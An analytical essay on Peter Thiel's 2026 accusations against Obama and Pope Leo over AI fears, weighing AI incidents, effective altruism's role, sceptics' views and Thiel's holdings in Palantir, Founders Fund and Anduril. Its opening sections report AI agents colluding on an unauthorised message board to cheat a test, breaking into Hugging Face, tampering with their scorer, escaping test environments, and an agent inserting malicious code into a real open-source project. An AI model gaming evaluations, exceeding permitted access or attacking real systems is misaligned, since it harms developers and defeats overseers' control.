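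### Two incidents in 2026

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

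Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that after the agents found the answers, they tried to manipulate the system that would score them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she compares them to students who steal an answer key and then try to swap the surveillance footage that could expose them.

The attack shows that many agents can work together towards a goal by means nobody wanted, without their developer noticing. They seem to have been trying to get a good score, and the attack does not show that they sought power or meant to hurt anyone. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His larger fear depends on much more capable agents having similar motives. Companies have strong reason to train such motives out of their models, but OpenAI had the same reason before July and the attack still happened.

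OpenAI restricted the investigation to the week of 7 to 13 July, although its teams had seen agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to go through, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They do not believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

The other incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developer rejected the malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute knew of no real-world harm but treated the matter as "a serious security incident",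 Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 test runs with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters against misuse, so finding such actions in 8% of the runs does not mean that 8% of ordinary uses would go wrong. According to iTnews, the institute said that these conditions did not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation.

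According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, the institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but was not yet certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Its early analysis was mixed. An agent that mistakes a real project for part of an exercise is careless but not malicious. Anthropic similarly found, in separate incidents of its own, that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet. But Anthropic also found "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to complete a task.

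The two incidents show that the fear of AI systems doing damage nobody asked for had a basis in fact when Obama and Leo spoke that September. They don't come close to showing that AI will destroy humanity, which is a larger fear.

### Effective altruism's influence

Thiel is right that effective altruism has been closely involved in AI. Open Philanthropy, long the movement's largest funder and now called Coefficient Giving, awarded OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It has also funded Redwood Research, and it used to employ Cotra. Two donors with ties to the movement, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the movement's best-known supporters, invested about $500 million in Anthropic before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in 2022.

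A defender of Thiel could therefore say that the people who investigated the Hugging Face attack were not neutral. But OpenAI, which had good reason to play down the attack, published its own technical report on it, and the British institute that reported on Mythos 5 is a government body.

Funding can help a movement spread its ideas, but it isn't evidence of how many employees accept them, or why. "Brainwashed" implies that they have stopped judging the evidence for themselves. It would help to survey employees on whether they began worrying about AI before or after they got involved in effective altruism. Marks's remark about senior staff doesn't settle the question, because senior people have usually seen more evidence, but those at Anthropic may also have had closer ties to the movement.

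Concern about AI is much older than effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that got its name in 2011, and is unlikely to stem entirely from it. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The Vatican took the risk of extinction seriously in its 2025 note on AI, as did the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal in November 2026.

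Effective altruists probably made the fear of extinction more common in AI companies. They spread it with money, arguments and jobs, which is how people usually spread ideas, and Thiel also tries to change minds with his lectures.

### Researchers who think the larger fears are overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, are among the best-known sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and objected to treating it as something like a separate species. They expected its largest effects to take decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They also warned that drastic measures against superintelligence could backfire by concentrating power. Thiel shares that worry about concentrated power,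 but their argument does not depend on his belief in an Antichrist.

AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes Kapoor and Narayanan's timetable look less reliable, but a technology can improve quickly in the laboratory and still spread slowly through the economy. They returned to the subject two days after Amodei's essay, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They take a position between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and say the safety community has largely seen the attacks as an alignment crisis.

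This disagreement matters for policy. If the main problem is weak security, companies can do a lot by building stronger barriers around their tests. Cotra calls relying on barriers alone a "losing battle", arguing that agents will soon be much more capable and will look for gaps if their motives stay the same.

In *Some of All Fears*, technology commentator Sharp (2026) considered anxiety about AI rational but objected to the tone of the September debate, calling ten days of it "absurd and irresponsible".

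If the sceptics are right, Hubinger and Amodei are too worried. The risks to jobs and from weapons would remain, because they do not depend on superintelligence. A pope or a former president who repeats leading researchers' mistake may still be sincere.

### Whether companies profit from fear

A warning that a product could take over the world also advertises how powerful it is. Safety rules can also help large companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on them, while a company with $40 million spends half. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this.

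A slowdown could also suit whichever company is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated plan would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. In most industries, rivals who agreed to improve their products more slowly would risk breaking competition law, which is presumably one reason Amodei says some of the coordination would need government support.

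These motives could explain what chief executives say, but they fit the employees less well. When Hubinger told the public that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, the company was reportedly weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at almost $2 trillion. His statement seemed unlikely to attract investors. The argument about small competitors is also weaker for rules like those in the Senate talks, which would cover only the most advanced models. Most start-ups would pay nothing to comply, although the rules might seriously burden a company trying to catch up with the leaders.

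Even if the companies have exaggerated the danger for profit, this does little to support Thiel's case against Obama and Leo. Neither man sells AI, and the companies would have misled them too. Karpf does not trust Amodei with so much power even if his concern is genuine, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Both points are arguments for the outside regulation that Thiel opposes.

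## Thiel's own financial and political interests

Critics attribute Thiel's hostility to regulation to self-interest, as he does Obama's and Leo's warnings about AI. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". The constraints Lichtenberg lists include the European Union's AI Act and demands that Palantir explain its surveillance algorithms. Much of the portfolio is private, but part of the critics' claim can be checked against company filings and election records.

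### Palantir

Thiel's largest documented holding is in Palantir, where he is also a director. On 6 April 2026 he had 98 million shares, about 4% of the total, according to Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026). At the closing price on the last day of 2025, they were worth $17.4 billion. The price then fell. *Peter Thiel Plans Major Share Sale Amid Strong Earnings at Palantir* (Miller, 2026) reported in March that Thiel planned to sell 2 million shares for about $280 million, which implies a price of $140 a share. At that price, 98 million shares would be worth $13.7 billion.

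Smiley estimates Thiel's fortune at $40 billion, so Palantir probably accounts for between a third and a half of it. Thiel has also pledged 10.6 million Palantir shares as security for personal debts. Lenders can demand more security when pledged shares lose value, so a sharp fall in the price could hurt him sooner than other shareholders.

Some of Thiel's shares carry ten votes each, which gives him 7.9% of the votes in his own right. He and two other founders, Alexander Karp and Stephen Cohen, also control a special class of stock that brings their combined share of the votes to just under 50%. A proposal that all three oppose can pass only if almost every other shareholder supports it.

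### Founders Fund

Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invests in companies that build AI. In February 2026 it was one of five firms that co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, behind two lead investors, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). It has also been adding to its biggest AI investments, including OpenAI and the data-centre builder Crusoe. Kruppa's *Founders Fund Shifts From Caution to Concentrated Bets on AI* reports that Thiel told investors scale would determine success in the AI race.

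Another of its companies is Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. Thiel may share control of more than 10% of Anduril through related entities, according to Palantir's proxy statement. In 2025 Anduril paid Palantir $17.7 million for products and services, and Palantir invested $40 million in Anduril. Hornstein's *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril* describes a funding round expected to value Anduril at $60 billion. A 10% stake would then be worth $6 billion, but much of that presumably belongs to the people and institutions whose money Founders Fund manages.

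In May 2026 Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, raised $6 billion for later-stage investments, including $1.5 billion from its senior managers and employees, Thiel among them (Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026)). Neither his part of the $1.5 billion nor his share of the firm's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI is public, so outsiders cannot calculate what a rule on frontier models would cost him.

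Pirate Wires published a long account of the Nashville lectures. Its founder, Mike Solana, is the chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, according to Talking Points Memo. He therefore has a professional interest in Thiel's reputation, which is a reason for caution about any claim that only the Pirate Wires account supports.

### His hedge fund's trades

Thiel's hedge fund, Thiel Macro, must report the US-listed shares it holds at the end of each quarter. The reports leave out private companies and bets that a price will fall, and they don't show when the fund bought a share or what it paid.

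| End of quarter | Reported value | Main holdings | Lectures around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $212 million | Nvidia, about 40% | None |
| September 2025 | $74 million | Tesla, Microsoft, Apple | San Francisco |
| December 2025 | None | None | Paris, in January |
| March 2026 | None | None | Rome |
| June 2026 | $419 million | Amazon, an oil producer and power companies | None |
| September 2026 | $460 million | A fund of chip companies, Amazon, an oil producer | Nashville |

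Thiel Macro sold all 537,742 of its Nvidia shares in the third quarter of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). It sold its Tesla, Microsoft and Apple shares in the next quarter (The Daily Hodl, *Billionaire Peter Thiel Dumps $74,400,000 Stake in Three Assets*, 2026). After two quarters with no US shares to report, in 2026 it reported a large position in Amazon and in companies that generate or deliver electricity, which AI data centres need in great quantities (*Thiel Macro Rebuilds an Eight-Name 13F Around Power and Amazon*).

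The September figures are from two days after the first Nashville lecture. Phillips (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel Sold Every Utility Stock He Owned and Bet $161 Million* that by then the fund had sold its shares in four utilities and put $161 million into chip companies. Chip companies, Amazon and a small holding in Microsoft made up 62% of its reported shares. By mid-November the chip investment had lost $37 million.

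The AI investments the fund held in September are a poor explanation for Thiel's accusation against Obama and the pope, because he gave much the same lectures in Paris and Rome, when the fund reported no shares at all at the nearest quarter-end. The investments are also small by his standards. A 1% fall in Palantir's price would cost him roughly as much as losing the entire chip investment.

Palantir is a better candidate, because he has owned a large part of it throughout.

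### Donations in 2025 and 2026

Thiel gave $3 million, his biggest political donation in years, to help defeat a proposed California tax on billionaires' wealth, according to *Peter Thiel makes his biggest donation in years* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In February 2026, after sitting out the 2024 elections, he gave $1.5 million to Club for Growth Action, the campaign arm of a group that opposes high taxes and government regulation (Bloomberg, *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC*, 2026).

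The tax donation clearly served his financial interests but had nothing to do with AI. The gift to Club for Growth Action could help candidates who oppose many kinds of regulation, including AI rules.

An investor who wanted to stop AI regulation would most obviously have given to Leading the Future, a political group that favours light rules. Its main donors in 2025 included Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife each gave $12.5 million. The news site NOTUS does not list Thiel among the main donors. He may have given less, given later, or funded advocacy through a group that does not have to name its donors. Still, as far as is publicly known, he has spent more opposing a tax on billionaires than opposing AI rules.

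### Which rules would cost him money

How AI regulation would affect Thiel's companies depends heavily on the rule. A rule requiring tests of frontier models would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which build those models. Palantir mostly connects its customers' data to models that other companies make. If testing delayed each new model by a month, Palantir and its competitors would all get it a month later.

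Limits on surveillance would hurt Palantir much more. City, state and federal governments use its software to support surveillance by police and the immigration enforcement agency. A law that stopped an agency from combining tax, health and travel records, for example, could give it less reason to buy the software. Some shareholders already want closer scrutiny. The ballot for the June 2026 annual meeting included proposals for an independent report on how Palantir checks military uses of its products, a human rights assessment, and fuller disclosure of political spending, according to a summary by Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company votes. Palantir's board, including Thiel, recommended voting against all of them.

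Leo wants binding limits on AI, above all in war. Limits on military AI would affect Anduril and Palantir, so his programme threatens Thiel's known holdings more directly than Obama's concern with safety, jobs and children does. Leo has also criticised how migrants are treated by an administration that uses Palantir's software to enforce immigration law.

Thiel also has a financial interest in the accusation about China, though that doesn't show that the race with China is imaginary. Palantir and Anduril sell to the American armed forces, and a government that sees itself in such a race is likely to spend more on their products.

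Some regulation could make Thiel richer. Fixed compliance costs would weigh less on Anthropic and OpenAI than on smaller rivals, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced that it would delay its next model. If Founders Fund still held its stake in Anthropic, it gained from a decision that was a step in the wrong direction according to Thiel's theory. A government that monitored data centres, as Thiel fears, would also need software to combine records from many places. Palantir sells such software and could gain the government as a customer.

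Thiel's remarks also do not always serve his investments, which suggests that money is not his only motive. In Aspen he accused Anthropic of planning to rig the 2028 election, four months after his firm had helped lead an investment in the company.

### Vance

Thiel's political interests are easiest to see in his relationship with Vance, which Hale describes. The two met when Vance was at Yale Law School, and Vance later worked at Thiel's investment fund Mithril Capital. In February 2021 Thiel took him to his first meeting with Trump, at Mar-a-Lago. Thiel then gave $15 million, more than three times the two recent donations combined, to Protect Ohio Values, a group that supported Vance's successful 2022 Senate campaign.

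Thiel also influenced Vance's religion. In *Communion*, a memoir published in June 2026, Vance writes that a lecture Thiel gave at Yale in 2011 weakened his atheism. Vance later joined the Catholic Church, whose leader Thiel is now attacking.

Hale (2025) reports in *JD Vance’s Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist* that Thiel said in the leaked San Francisco talks that he had urged Vance to ignore the pope on moral questions and simply pray for him. Hale is a committed critic of Thiel and Vance, and he paraphrases the advice. In the milder version reported by Reason, which is friendlier to Thiel, Thiel said Vance was too close to the pope and hoped they would have more conflicts. Both accounts indicate that Thiel wanted more distance between Vance and Leo, but they leave unclear whether he wanted Vance to disregard Leo on everything or only to stop deferring to him in politics.

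Vance has kept some distance from Thiel in public. When his book came out, he called Thiel a very unorthodox Christian and said, "Sometimes I disagree with him. Sometimes I agree with him." But he had not responded to Thiel's attacks on Leo by 25 September, the day after the Berlin interview, according to Hale. He has criticized the Vatican on different grounds, saying on Fox News at the start of July that he did not see Leo as an anti-capitalist but found some of the Vatican's statements on immigration "troubling" (Raw Story's *JD Vance's latest jab at Pope Leo falls on deaf ears* (2026)). That criticism matches Thiel's hope for more conflict, but a vice president defending his government's immigration policy could have made it without a donor's advice.

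By Thiel's reasoning, the popularity charge also applies to Vance, but Thiel is not known to have accused him of it. In a podcast interview on 31 August, Vance called a chatbot that flatters its users "satanic" (Hale, 2026, *Vance Defends Trump’s Mockery of Christ After Warning of the Golden Calf*). He is widely expected to run for president in 2028, and polls already showed that most Americans were wary of AI. He therefore had more to gain from criticising it than Obama, who cannot run again, or Leo, who faces no election. Vance may well mean what he says about flattering chatbots, but Thiel would then need a reason to believe him and not the other two.

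Thiel's political loyalties could explain the omission. Obama leads opinion in the Democratic Party, which Vance would have to beat, and Leo is the most prominent Catholic critic of the administration Vance serves in. Discrediting them on AI would help Vance. This explanation is only an inference from who benefits, so it has the same weakness as Thiel's inference about Obama and the pope.

### The same standard for all three men

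Having something to gain from a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false or that the person making it doesn't believe it. Thiel has billions of dollars at stake in companies that some AI rules would affect, Obama wants his party to win, and Leo leads a Church that would like attention to shift away from its scandals. If such interests were enough to prove bad faith, they would prove it of all three men, though Thiel's are the best documented.

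Dates are a better test, and they support Thiel as well as the pope. Thiel was already using Girard and Schmitt to think about a world without separate states in *The Straussian Moment*, an essay written in 2004 and published in 2007. In 2011 he argued in National Review that technological progress had stalled. Both pieces appeared more than a decade before ChatGPT, so he cannot have invented these views to protect his investments in today's AI companies. Similarly, the Vatican's work on AI in 2020 and Obama's in 2016 came before attacking AI could win much public approval.

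The early dates rule out a motive that appeared only with the AI boom, but they do not rule out older interests for either Thiel or the Vatican. Thiel had helped to found Palantir in 2003, and he was already a technology investor with reasons to dislike regulators. *The Straussian Moment* recommends secret cooperation among the world's intelligence services rather than debates at the United Nations. That is an odd preference for someone afraid of unaccountable global power, and Palantir was being built to serve intelligence agencies. The Vatican's early interest in AI might similarly reflect a long-standing wish to have a say in how the world uses technology.

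Thiel's interests also matter more when listeners have to take his word. Anyone can examine his argument that a worldwide ban would need intrusive inspectors, and its strength doesn't depend on whether he owns shares. But Thiel is not known to have supported the popularity charge with any evidence of what Obama and Leo were thinking, so a listener who accepts it is mostly relying on his judgement of two men whose success would be bad for his companies and his political allies.
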